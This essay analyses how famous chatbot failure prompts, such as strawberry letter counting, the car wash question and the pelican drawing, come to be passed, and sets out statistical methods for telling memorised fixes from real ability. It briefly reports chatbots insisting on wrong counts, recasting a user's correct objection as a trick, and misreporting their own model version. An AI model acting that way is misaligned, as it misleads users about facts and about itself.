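Saturation describes results regardless of their cause, and a measure can become unreliable long before it is saturated. If two companies store the right answer to a question that all other models still fail, the test looks as hard as ever, but a pass by either company's model no longer shows that it has the skill.

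## How a known prompt comes to be answered correctly

Suppose a chatbot that used to answer "walk" to the car wash question now answers "drive". This could have happened in at least six ways, some of which don't require anyone at the company to have heard of the question. They have different effects on how the chatbot answers a user's next question, so a tester outside the company can sometimes tell them apart.

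| Route | Who acts, and must they intend a fix? | Variants | With web search off | Altered spellings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data includes discussion of the prompt | People who post about it and developers who collect web text; no | Mostly still fail | Still right | Often fail | Weak |
| Developers add the prompt or similar items in post-training | Developers; usually yes | Fail after one item, improve after many varied ones | Still right | Same as variants | Weak for the famous prompts |
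| A system prompt carries an instruction | The chatbot's operator; yes | Improve if the instruction is general | Still right | Improve if the instruction is general | Strong |
| Web search finds articles about the test | Writers of the articles; no | Fail unless the articles explain the principle | Fails again | Mostly fail | Strong, but from few cases |
| The question goes to a reasoning mode or a code tool | The user or the operator's software; no | Improve | Still right | Improve | Fairly strong for reasoning, little for code |
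| The ability improves | Developers, for any reason; no | Improve | Still right | Improve | Strong for some models |

Altered spellings, such as "strrawberry", matter mainly for letter counting. The routes can also combine. For example, a system prompt can tell the model to reason step by step, and a model trained on counting problems may have learned to write out the letters before counting them.

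### Picking up the answer from the web

Pretraining is the route that needs the least planning. People write about a failure, and a developer collects their posts along with the rest of the public web. Early posts mostly quote the wrong answer, so they may not teach the right one. Later articles that explain the trick are more useful for training. A commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a post about GPT-4 passing problems its predecessor had failed, also thought that scraped blog posts might not have helped, though examples OpenAI had written on purpose surely would have.

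Users' own tests can end up in training data too. In the methodology for his car wash tests, chorrocks explains that he deletes each chat afterwards because some systems use old conversations for training or look them up when answering.

With most training data secret, there is little direct evidence for this route, though a model's date can sometimes rule it out.

### Did developers train on the strawberry question?

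Rabe and colleagues claim in an appendix to their paper on spelling that the question "has been explicitly trained into recent models". Their only support for this is two screenshots from 7 January 2026.

Screenshots can't establish the claim, because they show a model's reply but not how it learned to give it. A model might recognise the question instantly, or answer "three" where three is wrong, because a developer trained it on the question or because its training data included thousands of posts about strawberries. The appendix also doesn't give the number of attempts behind the two screenshots. Training records or a statement from a developer would be much better evidence.

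Another, more informative appendix has screenshots from 16 November 2025. Rabe and colleagues report that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered the direct question correctly by then, but that small changes to it could still lead to wrong answers. Gemini failed when the question misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a distracting parenthesis. Other failures involved misspelled and made-up words.

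We would expect this pattern from a memorised answer, but a model that can count letters, though unreliably, could also produce it. An unusual spelling splits into unfamiliar tokens, and the model has probably seen "strawberry" spelled out far more often than any misspelling of it. The screenshots are therefore only weak evidence that anyone trained a model on the famous question.

### The GPT-3 dispute of 2022

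People were arguing about this kind of fix before ChatGPT existed. In January 2022 Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, published silly answers from OpenAI's GPT-3. When he asked the same questions in March, he got sensible answers. In Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022), he concluded that OpenAI was probably paying people to write good answers by hand. OpenAI had said that about 40 contractors labelled training data for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions better.

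Smith's best evidence was that GPT-3's answer to one question changed overnight. On 18 March, he asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, and GPT-3 answered that it "depends on the situation". On 19 March, its answer was the match. He then asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, and GPT-3 replied that there was no definitive answer. He took this failure as confirmation that people had corrected only the answer to the original question.

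The statistician Andrew Gelman repeated the accusation on his blog, in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), and readers offered two other explanations. The first was chance, since GPT-3 normally samples its answers at random. One reader asked it the campfire question several times and got different answers, including that either a match or a bat would work. But Smith said that GPT-3 had repeatedly given one answer to many of his questions on one day and repeatedly given a different answer the next, which chance doesn't explain well.

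The second explanation fits better. OpenAI offered two versions of the model, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. A reader ran Smith's questions on both with the randomness turned off. The older version's answers largely matched the ones Smith got on 18 March, and the newer version's answers largely matched the ones from 19 March. Smith had probably switched models without noticing. A newer model that was better on average could easily still fail the question about the box.

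An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register's Katyanna Quach that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith wrote "I was mistaken", though he was still puzzled by the overnight change. Gelman added a correction and changed his headline.

The denial doesn't cover everything a developer might do. The writer Gwern pointed out in the same discussion that OpenAI reserved the right to use customers' data to improve its models, and that a small round of extra training could be cheap enough to run weekly or even daily. He thought this would be good if the corrections carried over to other questions.

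Whether they carried over was also disputed. In *Humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human*, a discussion of Gelman's post, one reader tried variants of Smith's question about adding sour milk to grape juice. GPT-3 still answered no for sour cream in grape juice, but answered that sour cream in wine was a matter of personal preference. The reader concluded that people had supplied some of the answers directly. A couple of variants can't show that, for the same reason Smith's question about the box couldn't.

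#### Retesting the whole list

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two critics of language models, published a long list of GPT-3's answers in August 2020. OpenAI had nearly two years to patch the failures before June 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander tried six prompts that GPT-3 had failed and found that the current version got four of them right. Davis and Marcus then reran almost the whole list in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022).

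| Year | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The 2020 figures count most prompts twice, at two settings. The five-point rise in successes is small enough to be chance. Some answers also got worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but five in 2022. Alexander couldn't have noticed this kind of decline because he retested only failures.

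If OpenAI had trained the model on corrected answers to the published list, it should have got far more than half of the prompts right. The rerun is therefore good evidence that OpenAI didn't patch the list wholesale, although it can't rule out a few individual corrections. In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus made only the weaker claim that specific examples might have been added "for all we know", since OpenAI kept its training data secret.

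### Instructions in the system prompt

In 2025, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet included an instruction for counting words, letters and characters. Claude was to think step by step, count explicitly by "assigning a number to each", and answer only after it had finished (quoted in Breunig, 2025, *Claude's System Prompt*).

Breunig calls lines like this hot fixes, meaning quick repairs to a product already in use. The instruction doesn't mention strawberries and applies to every word. It works around the token problem by getting the model to write out the letters. Anthropic hasn't said that the strawberry question prompted the instruction, and the quoted text doesn't show how much it helped.

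The way Anthropic writes system prompts shows how a famous failure could lead to such a line. *Claude 3.7 System Prompt*, by lennxa, quotes a description of the process by Amanda Askell, a researcher at the company. The developers collect messages that the model handles badly and look for a prompt that corrects them. Then they check for cases where the new prompt misfires, add more messages and repeat. A question that thousands of people have posted would be an obvious one to collect, but checking the prompt against more messages pushes the developers towards a general instruction.

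The same system prompt, as reproduced by Willison (2025), required Claude to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word to confirm that it wasn't "dealing with a new variant". This instruction addresses the opposite problem, in which a model gives the famous answer to a question that only looks familiar.

The published prompt for Claude 4, released in May 2025, no longer included the counting instruction. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, thinks Anthropic had almost certainly moved the fix into post-training, by rewarding the model for counting step by step. He thinks another problem, flattery, arose too late to be fixed in training. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had become notorious for flattering users about a month before Claude 4's release, and Claude 4's prompt included a new instruction not to open replies with praise.

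This is a sensible guess about how a fix moves from the prompt into the model, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. The instruction might also have become unnecessary because the new model was better at counting in general.

The absence of an instruction from a published system prompt also doesn't prove that the model wasn't given one. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes one version of the prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search off, while other chats use unpublished versions. Updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, through which programmers send text straight to the model. A tester who suspects that a hidden instruction is responsible for a correct answer can therefore ask the same model through the API, without a system prompt.

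#### How well an instruction holds up

Jo's two studies of the car wash question show that an instruction can greatly improve a model's answers, but that other instructions can easily undo the improvement. Both studies used STAR, a template covering situation, task, action and result. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0 correct answers out of 20 to 17. Telling the model only that it was an expert adviser left its score at 0.

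Jo attributes the improvement to the "task" step. In all 17 correct answers, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it had written about getting the person there. The template makes the model state the purpose of the trip before recommending anything, though it contains no facts about cars.

Sonnet 4.6's perfect score over 100 runs with the template alone suggests a true failure rate below about 3%. But *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* doesn't report any runs of Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so we can't tell how much of the score came from the template and how much from the newer model.

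The template scored only 0 and 6 out of 20 inside the longer prompt of Jo's interview coach, whose instructions had grown to more than 60 lines. The two tests used the same instructions with different user profiles. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one separate trial, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, stated that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving.

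That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, and Jo didn't test it with only the answer-first instructions removed. We expect the template to help with other errands too, since it never mentions a car wash, but neither study tested this.

The product also kept a store of prepared answers, and replies from such a product may not come from the language model. A programming error made it treat "should i walk or drive" as nearly identical to "tell me about yourself", because both are 22 characters long, so the car wash question received an unrelated prepared answer.

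### Search, reasoning and code

In Opper's test, Sonar Pro's reply cited pages about the car wash question itself, which is still the clearest case of web search supplying the answer. A model can also recognise a famous question without searching, so a remark like Grok's that this is a popular test doesn't show whether it searched. The simplest check is to ask again with search turned off.

Microsoft's Copilot caused a similar problem for chorrocks by bringing in material from his workspace. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, he describes adding an instruction to ignore the web, his files and earlier conversations. GPT-5.2 then passed in Copilot with its reasoning mode off, although it had failed in ChatGPT with the same setting. But he had also told the model to use "only your own reasoning", which might have been enough to change the answer, so the result doesn't show that Copilot improved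 the model.

Reasoning made a clear difference within ChatGPT. On 3 May 2026, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with reasoning off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. Most of these results come from single runs, but the pattern is consistent.

With reasoning off, the four GPT models gave the same wrong answer, word for word. Four different models sampling their words at random would almost never do that. The result is closer to one failure than to four, since ChatGPT may have been sending the question to one model whichever name the user selected, or reusing a stored reply.

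Software sometimes sets how long a model reasons. Grok 4.3's automatic setting recommended walking after two seconds, while its "Fast" setting recommended driving after four seconds and its "Expert" setting recommended driving after 23 seconds. If a company changes the rule that determines when a model reasons, the answer to a famous prompt can change even though the model's parameters haven't.

Code should be even more reliable for counting letters, however odd the spelling, as long as the model copies the word correctly into the program. The failures that Rabe and colleagues found with made-up words suggest that the chatbots they tried weren't routinely using code in November 2025.

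### The failure that disappeared in six days

DeepSeek R1 failed the car wash question on 27 April 2026 with reasoning on. Its written reasoning reached the right answer, but it then treated the question as a riddle and settled on walking. On 3 May it again described the question as a riddle but kept the right answer.

chorrocks writes that DeepSeek had updated the model in between, and he makes no claim about whether the car wash test had anything to do with it. He cites announcements for new models from xAI and Mistral but none for this update. The two runs can't establish that there was one. If an unchanged model answers correctly with probability *p*, the chance that it fails once and then passes is

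(1 − *p*) × *p*

which is 25% when *p* is one half. A model that hadn't changed at all could therefore produce this result up to a quarter of the time. chorrocks also retested many other systems, so it isn't surprising that at least one of them improved. Ten runs on each date would have been much more informative.

Mistral's chatbot, by contrast, got worse on this prompt. Two of its three modes answered correctly in March, but none did in May, after the company had replaced the underlying model with a newer one.

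The combined results show no obvious improvement across the industry after more than two months of publicity. Before May, chorrocks had recorded 25 correct answers in 38 runs, or 66%. In the May batch, models from the companies he had already covered got 27 out of 41 right, also 66%, and models from three newly added companies got 3 out of 10. The mix of models and settings changed between the batches, and the Copilot runs used a different prompt, so the comparison isn't exact.

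Claude did well in May, but chorrocks notes that people had tested it on this question more than any other company's models, so it might have learned the answer from that exposure. This is possible for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out on 16 April, but much less likely for Opus 4.6, which Willison says came out on 5 February, ten days before the post that made the question famous.

### When the ability improves

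Opus 4.6's release date also makes its earlier result more informative. When it got ten out of ten in Opper's test, the question had been circulating for only a few days. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, both from 2025, also had perfect scores. Opper used no system prompt, so a hidden instruction from the chatbot's operator probably doesn't explain the results. Unless the question had circulated earlier, or the companies quietly changed their models within days, these models must have answered it using what they had learned from other material.

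A model could still answer correctly without the right skill. In Li and colleagues' paired scenarios, Opus 4.6 sometimes kept choosing the cautious action after they had removed the reason for it. Similarly, a model released before the question was published can't have been trained on it, but could still get it right because it tends to recommend driving.

The best evidence of a real improvement in letter counting comes from two models that Rabe and colleagues trained on identical text. Both were trained on any discussion of strawberries in that text, so contamination can't explain why the model with spelling in its embeddings counted better. That model also named the letter in a given position correctly more often (16.2% against 10.3%) and scored slightly higher on most of the general benchmarks the team tried.

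Its correct answer to the strawberry question is weaker evidence, because a model that still miscounted most words could easily get one right by luck. The improvement also had limits. When Rabe and colleagues asked the two models to spell 100 words backwards, neither got any right, and both usually wrote the word forwards.

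## The strawberry question before and after its announced fix

OpenAI announced on 28 April 2026 that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry". People had been asking the question for about two years, and one of OpenAI's models had already answered it correctly 100 times out of 100 in August 2025. It is therefore hard to say what changed in April.

### From bug report to meme

A user of OpenAI's developer forum reported the miscount as a bug, in a thread called *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*. The user listed steps to reproduce the error, rated its severity as medium and wrote that ChatGPT kept answering two however often they asked. The thread existed by 19 June 2024, when w_c_online (2024) replied to it.

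Other users soon tried to get around the problem. One asked ChatGPT to write and run a program to count the r's in the misspelled "strrawberries", and the program correctly found four. Another asked how many balls would land in a bucket if you dropped one in for every r. A third had the model spell out "strawberry" while keeping a running count. The count reached three, but the reply then marked three as incorrect and went back to two.

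By late August the question was a meme. The linguistics blog Language Log collected examples in *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024). The novelist John Scalzi complained that you could convince a chatbot that the word had a third r, then ask again in the same conversation and get the wrong answer. ChatGPT told another user that he had "cleverly split up the word" to make it look as if there were three.

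Readers who tried it themselves got more mixed results. One got correct answers for "raspberry" and "loganberry", and another got one for "strawberry" itself. A third used Gemini, which at the time showed several drafts of each reply, and got one correct draft on one try and none on the next.

### The project called Strawberry

At the time, OpenAI was developing a reasoning model under the name Strawberry, as Reuters reported in July 2024. Many people assumed the name referred to the question. Every's *OpenAI's New Model, Strawberry, Explained* introduces the model with ChatGPT's failure to count the r's. But Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement quoted by Willison that the team "just chose a random word" and that, as far as they knew, it was a coincidence.

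A later Vietnamese article, CafeF's *OpenAI từng đặt tên bí danh cho model AI của mình*, claims that OpenAI confirmed the opposite, without naming anyone at the company. Brown's statement is better evidence because he made it under his own name.

OpenAI knew about the question by the time it introduced the model as o1 in September 2024, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), one of the company's tests had o1-preview decipher a scrambled sentence, and the model took dozens of steps to arrive at "There are three R's in Strawberry." This was a test of code-breaking, so it doesn't show that o1 could count letters.

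ChatGPT's ordinary model also seems to have started answering the question correctly at some point. Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* reports that GPT-4o had "strawberry" right "as of this morning" but still had trouble counting the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. So an apparent fix had already failed to extend to other counting tasks before 2026.

### GPT-5 and the b's in "blueberry"

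OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and advertised it as having PhD-level expertise. That day, the sociologist Kieran Healy asked it how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry". It answered three instead of two and defended that count through a long argument. Healy's posts about the exchange spread widely. One of his students tried the same question and got the right answer.

GPT-5 had a router, software that decides whether a question goes to a reasoning model or a quicker one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the router had been broken, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was, so it was unclear whether GPT-5 couldn't count b's or the question had gone to the wrong model.

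Max Woolf settled part of this on his blog, minimaxir, by asking ten models the same questions many times. Five of the models were from OpenAI, two each from Anthropic and Google, and one from Moonshot. He sent only the question, at default settings, and had a separate model extract the number from each reply.

Woolf asked each model 100 times how many r's are in "strawberry". Nine of the ten were right every time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered two or four. He then asked each model 274 times how many b's are in "blueberry". Most models got a perfect score again, but GPT-5 Chat did very badly. Many of its correct replies began with three b's and changed to two partway through. Woolf got the same poor results when he used OpenAI's API directly, so he ruled out the launch-day router as the cause.

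Woolf thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have probably all put the strawberry question in their training data. This is a reasonable suspicion about GPT-5 Chat, because the difference between its scores on "strawberry" and "blueberry" is far too large to be luck. But it isn't needed to explain the models that got both words right. They could count the b's in "blueberry" even though that meme was too recent for any of them to have trained on it.

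GPT-5 Chat might also have learned to answer "three" to questions about letters in berries. This would produce both the perfect score on "strawberry" and the mistakes on "blueberry" that Woolf quotes, without anyone having stored an answer to either question.

### Two r's again in December

After OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Gülen (2025) reported in *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* that ChatGPT was again answering two. It also answered two for "raspberry", though it correctly counted the letters in "Mississippi". Claude, Grok, Gemini, Qwen, Copilot and Perplexity all answered three for "strawberry".

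Gülen writes that GPT-5.2 gave its answer "without deviation", but doesn't give the number of attempts. The result is surprising because Woolf got 100 correct answers from GPT-5 Chat in August, and Rabe and colleagues' screenshot shows ChatGPT getting the question right in November. If all three reports are accurate, ChatGPT started getting wrong a question it had previously answered correctly. That could easily happen when a company replaces one model with another, and it suggests that OpenAI wasn't taking much care to keep the answer correct 15 months after using it in a demonstration.

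Gülen's explanation is that the other chatbots split the word into different tokens. This doesn't explain Copilot's answer if Copilot was running on an OpenAI model, as the article seems to accept, because a model uses the same tokenizer in every product.

In Opper's test *How many R's are in strawberry?*, six models voted for a number and explained their choice. GPT-5.2's vote was recorded as two, but in its explanation it spelled out the word and counted three. The model may have voted before it counted. The vote could also be a formatting error, because three was the third option, which is number 2 if you count from zero as programmers do.

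### "At long last"

ChatGPT's official account announced the fix in a post on X on 28 April 2026. The text was "at long last", and according to Phonandroid's *ChatGPT sait enfin combien il y a de "r"*, the post included a screenshot of ChatGPT giving the right answer. The post also showed ChatGPT passing the car wash question. 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT наконец-то может ответить на вопрос, который был ему не под силу* pointed out that the post didn't specify which model had produced the answers.

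The X user Nathan Espinoza replied "not so fast", with a screenshot in which ChatGPT counted one r in "cranberry", which has three. In 9to5Google's tests, ChatGPT answered the two questions from the announcement correctly but repeatedly gave the same wrong answer for "cranberry".

TechRadar ran its own test on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released five days earlier. The model counted three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry", and when the writer questioned this, it replied that it had made a "counting error". It also failed the car wash question by recommending walking, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini answered that walking would be quicker but that you would need to bring the car to wash it. Grok made the same point about the car and added that the question had become a popular test of whether a person or an AI grasps the actual goal.

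OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained what it changed, though it was willing to explain similar oddities. The next day it published *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traced its models' new habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to incentives in training. A similar account of the strawberry answer would have settled much of the argument.

Models did better on later tests of "cranberry", but some still made mistakes. In Opper's *How many Rs are in Cranberry*, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 all answered three. Claude Opus 4.7 first answered two, then spelled out the word and corrected itself. Opper's *How many rs are in cranberry?* polled seven OpenAI models. Four, including GPT-5.5, voted for the correct answer, and the other three voted for two. Two of the wrong votes came with explanations that counted three r's, as did GPT-5.2's vote on "strawberry". Only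 GPT-5.2 argued for two. "Strawberry" itself is close to saturated, and all four models in Opper's *How many r are in strawberry?* got it right.

### Three explanations for the same screenshots

These are the results for OpenAI's models from around the time of the announcement and after it:

| Tester | Model | "Strawberry" | "Cranberry" | Car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espinoza | Not stated | Not reported | 1 | Not reported |
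| 9to5Google | Not stated | 3 | 1, repeatedly | Right |
| TechRadar | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 2 | Wrong |
| chorrocks, 3 May, reasoning off | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | Wrong |
| Opper, undated | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 3 | Not tested |

Most news outlets that covered the fix suspected it was narrow. TechRadar wrote that the answer "may have been hard-coded", and 9to5Google was similarly cautious. A narrow fix would explain why ChatGPT passed "strawberry" and failed "cranberry". But it would have to be very narrow, because "cranberry" also has three r's, and a model that had learned to answer "three" for any berry would have passed. A narrow fix also doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 failed the car wash question, which OpenAI had just said ChatGPT could answer. Perhaps the fix depended on the exact wording, or hadn't reached that model.

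Another possibility is that ChatGPT had become better at counting letters in general but still made mistakes. GPT-4o miscounted the r's in about 15% of words in the study by Conde and colleagues. If ChatGPT in April 2026 was no worse than that, and its users tried 20 different words, the chance that at least one came out wrong was

1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%

Somebody was therefore almost certain to find a word the model miscounted, such as "cranberry", and people would post that word. 9to5Google got the same wrong answer repeatedly, but that is only weak evidence against this explanation, because a model that counts most words correctly can still get one particular word wrong every time.

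The third explanation is that the testers were using different models, as some of them certainly were. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) calls that line of models ChatGPT's most used, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) explains that GPT-5.3 Instant remained the default until the company replaced it on 5 May. On 28 April, a user who hadn't changed any settings therefore had a different model from TechRadar's writer. That could explain why 9to5Google and TechRadar disagreed about the car wash.

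It doesn't so easily explain TechRadar's own results, since the same writer received a correct answer for "strawberry" and a wrong one for "cranberry" from what was supposed to be one model. This pair of answers also helps to compare the other two explanations. If a narrow fix makes "strawberry" always right and leaves the model wrong on half of other words, the chance of this pair is 50%. If the model instead counts 85% of all words correctly, the chance is 0.85 × 0.15, or about 13%. The pair is therefore about four times as likely under the narrow fix.

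But TechRadar chose "cranberry" because Espinoza had already shown ChatGPT failing on it. If a generally better model would also get this word wrong half the time, the chance of the pair of results rises to about 43% and the factor drops to 1.2, which removes almost all of the evidence for a narrow fix.

So a few screenshots can't settle the matter, though each is probably genuine. As usual, they omit details about the setup and number of attempts, and there is nothing to compare them with, because nobody seems to have published ChatGPT's results on "cranberry" from the week before the announcement. A few correct answers in May would be a sign of progress if it had failed every time until then, but would mean very little if it had already been passing half the time.

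I lean slightly towards a narrow fix of some kind, mostly because of Woolf's results for GPT-5 Chat, the only ones here with enough repetitions to rule out luck. But that model is from eight months earlier. The explanations are also compatible. For example, OpenAI could have trained one model on the famous question and another on counting in general.

In *how many e's are in strawberry?*, the blogger smileplease (2026) describes accidentally asking ChatGPT about e instead of r late at night on 4 May 2026. ChatGPT answered three, which looked so right that the blogger needed several more attempts to notice that "strawberry" has only one e. The blogger suspects OpenAI had trained the model to say "three" about this word. That's possible, but most of these attempts came from one sitting and one produced "two", so the answer wasn't completely fixed.

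ChatGPT told smileplease that it was GPT-5.3, but a chatbot's statement about its own version isn't reliable. In September 2026 the content creator Husk posted a video of ChatGPT's Voice mode insisting that "seventeen" has three e's, when it has four. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that the chatbot said it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that Voice was still using an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger one but hadn't done so here. When Husk asked why a user's objections wouldn't trigger that, the employee called it a "good point". This case confirms that ChatGPT can answer from a weaker model without the user knowing, but it doesn't show that this happened with "cranberry" in April.

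### What an answer is worth after a fix

We can repeat the earlier likelihood calculation for a question that developers have fixed. Suppose that models able to count letters now pass "strawberry" 99% of the time, and that other models pass 95% of the time because they have learned this one answer. These figures are invented too. A pass multiplies the odds that a model can count letters by

0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04

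and a failure multiplies them by

0.01 / 0.05 = 1/5

With even odds at the start, the two situations compare like this:

| | Unknown question | After a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Able models pass | 90% | 99% |
| Other models pass | 10% | 95% |
| Chance that the model is able, after a pass | 90% | 51% |
| Chance that the model is able, after a failure | 10% | 17% |
| Share of tests that end in failure | 50% | 3% |
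| Average information from one answer | 0.53 bits | 0.01 bits |

Since the fix, passing the strawberry question is almost no evidence that a model can count letters, but failing it is still strong evidence that the model can't. Both kinds of model now rarely fail. A model that can count can work out the answer if it doesn't remember it, so a model that can't count still fails five times as often.

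Failures have become rare, at 3% of tests, but they provide nearly all of the information. A failure gives about 0.35 bits and a pass about 0.0003, for an average of 0.01 bits per test. Somebody who tries the question once on each new model would see about one failure in 33 models and learn almost nothing from the rest.

This applies to a test you run yourself. The evidence is much weaker if 100 people try the question on one model and you hear only that somebody saw it fail. At least one person would see a failure 63% of the time with an able model and 99% of the time with one that can't count, so the report divides the odds that the model is able by only about 1.6. With 1,000 people, a failure is nearly certain either way, so hearing of one is almost no evidence. A failure also counts only against the model that produced the answer. Husk's video was evidence about GPT-Live-1, regardless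 of what the chatbot said about GPT-6.

### What the announcement itself changed

By announcing the fix, OpenAI told everyone at once that "strawberry" was no longer a good test and gave them a reason to look for another one. If the company had fixed the answer without telling anyone, the figures above would have been the same, and people would have gradually noticed that ChatGPT no longer got the question wrong.

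People started with "cranberry" the same day. Husk's earlier video about "seventeen", made within a week, showed models answering zero, three and five, and it led smileplease to try the question. By the end of May, people had moved on to Google. In *Google's AI may be smart enough to write code, but spelling?*, Divya (2026) describes users sharing screenshots in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, found an f in "Google" and two m's in "Gemini". I doubt the announcement caused all of this, since people had been testing other words since 2024. But a failure on a similar word is more fun to post after a company has claimed success.

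The announcement also gave people a claim to test. A wrong count had been evidence about how well ChatGPT counts letters, and now it was also evidence about whether OpenAI had told the truth. Read literally, the post claimed only that ChatGPT could now answer two particular questions. A wrong count for "cranberry" doesn't contradict that, but TechRadar's failed car wash test does, at least for GPT-5.5.

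Many readers took the post to mean more than that ChatGPT could now answer the strawberry question. 24tv.ua reported that OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT had learned to count letters in words correctly, a broader claim that a single wrong count is enough to refute. OpenAI never quite made that claim, but the phrase "at long last" encouraged this reading, because a memorised answer to one question would be little reason to celebrate.

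Healy had made a similar complaint about GPT-5. He thought companies couldn't sell a chatbot as a PhD-level expert and then blame users for being naive when it failed at something trivial. His blueberry question, too, tested the company's claims about the model as much as the model itself.

Google handled its own miscounts differently in May. It called counting letters within words "a known challenge for LLMs" and said it was working on a fix. Since it hadn't claimed to have fixed the problem, another screenshot of a miscount would make its product look bad but wouldn't contradict anything the company had said.

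## Telling a fixed answer from an improved ability

The screenshots from April 2026 couldn't show whether ChatGPT had learned to count letters or only to answer one famous letter-counting question. A tester can check by comparing the model's answers to that question and to variants of it, or by changing the question so that the original answer is wrong and seeing whether the model still gives it.

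### Comparing the famous prompt with its variants

Suppose a model always counts the r's in "strawberry" correctly but averages only 70% on 19 other words. That looks suspicious. But a model will find some words easier than others for ordinary reasons, and one of the 20 has to be the easiest. If nobody has worked on "strawberry", and it is no easier or harder than the rest, each word is equally likely to come first. (Statisticians call such items exchangeable.) With *m* variants, the probability that the famous prompt comes first by luck is

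1 / (*m* + 1)

which is 1/20, or 0.05, for 19 variants. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is nothing special about the prompt. Researchers conventionally use 0.05 as the threshold for statistical significance, so a tester who relies on ranking needs at least 19 variants. With nine, the p-value can't go below 0.1, however far ahead the famous prompt is.

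Ties weaken the result. If the model also gets four of the variants right every time, "strawberry" is one of five words tied for first, and the p-value rises to 5/20, or 0.25. The method therefore can't find anything suspicious in a model that passes nearly every variant, but such a model probably has the skill anyway.

Running the same prompts more often doesn't make up for having few of them. Max Woolf ran both of his berry questions often enough that random sampling can't explain why GPT-5 Chat did so much better on "strawberry" than on "blueberry". But one of the two words has to be easier, and it would be "strawberry" half the time even if OpenAI hadn't known about the question. More runs would measure the gap between the two words more precisely, but they wouldn't show how large such gaps usually are. Repetition does help to rank the variants, because a single run of each gives only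 a pass or a fail, and many variants would tie.

Woolf also tested other models, and most of them got both words right every time, so "blueberry" isn't simply a much harder word.

The calculation also assumes that the variants are as difficult as the famous prompt. For letter counting, a tester can choose words of the same length in which the letter occurs equally often, since CharBench found that these properties matter more than the number of tokens. But people share a prompt because models fail it, so a famous prompt was probably harder than its variants before the fix. A narrow fix can therefore improve results on the famous prompt without raising it to first place, in which case the ranking misses the fix.

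Comparing how much each pass rate changed between the old and new models avoids this problem. For example, the pass rate might rise from 20% to 50% on the famous prompt, a gain of 30 points, but only from 40% to 45% on its variants, a gain of five. This comparison requires results from before the fix, which nobody seems to have collected for "cranberry".

A tester should also choose the variants before seeing any results, and use more than one. Qwen3.6 beat Claude Opus 4.7 on the pelican, which gave Willison "a little glint of suspicion", so he used up one of his secret variants, a flamingo on a unicycle. Qwen's flamingo was better too. A few weeks later the Hacker News user Topfi asked the same model for a sloth on a skateboard and found the result barely recognisable. Whether a tester suspected Qwen of being trained for the pelican could therefore have depended on which variant they tried.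 Willison ran the model on his laptop and Topfi used a hosted copy, which could also have affected the results.

### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

In July 2026, *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) reported a much larger check. It paired each of eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with each of six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat), giving 48 prompts worded almost exactly like Willison's. Each of seven models drew every prompt three times, for a total of 1,008 pictures. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

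Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave every picture three ratings from 1 to 5, for the animal, the vehicle and how well the action made sense. Castillo averaged these into one score per picture. He expected a model specially trained on the prompt to draw unusually good pelicans, unusually good bicycles, or a pelican on a bicycle that was better than its other pelicans and bicycles would predict.

None of these appeared in the raw scores. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, bicycles came fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of the 48 combinations. If all 48 were equally difficult, it would rank 42nd or higher by luck 88% of the time (42/48).

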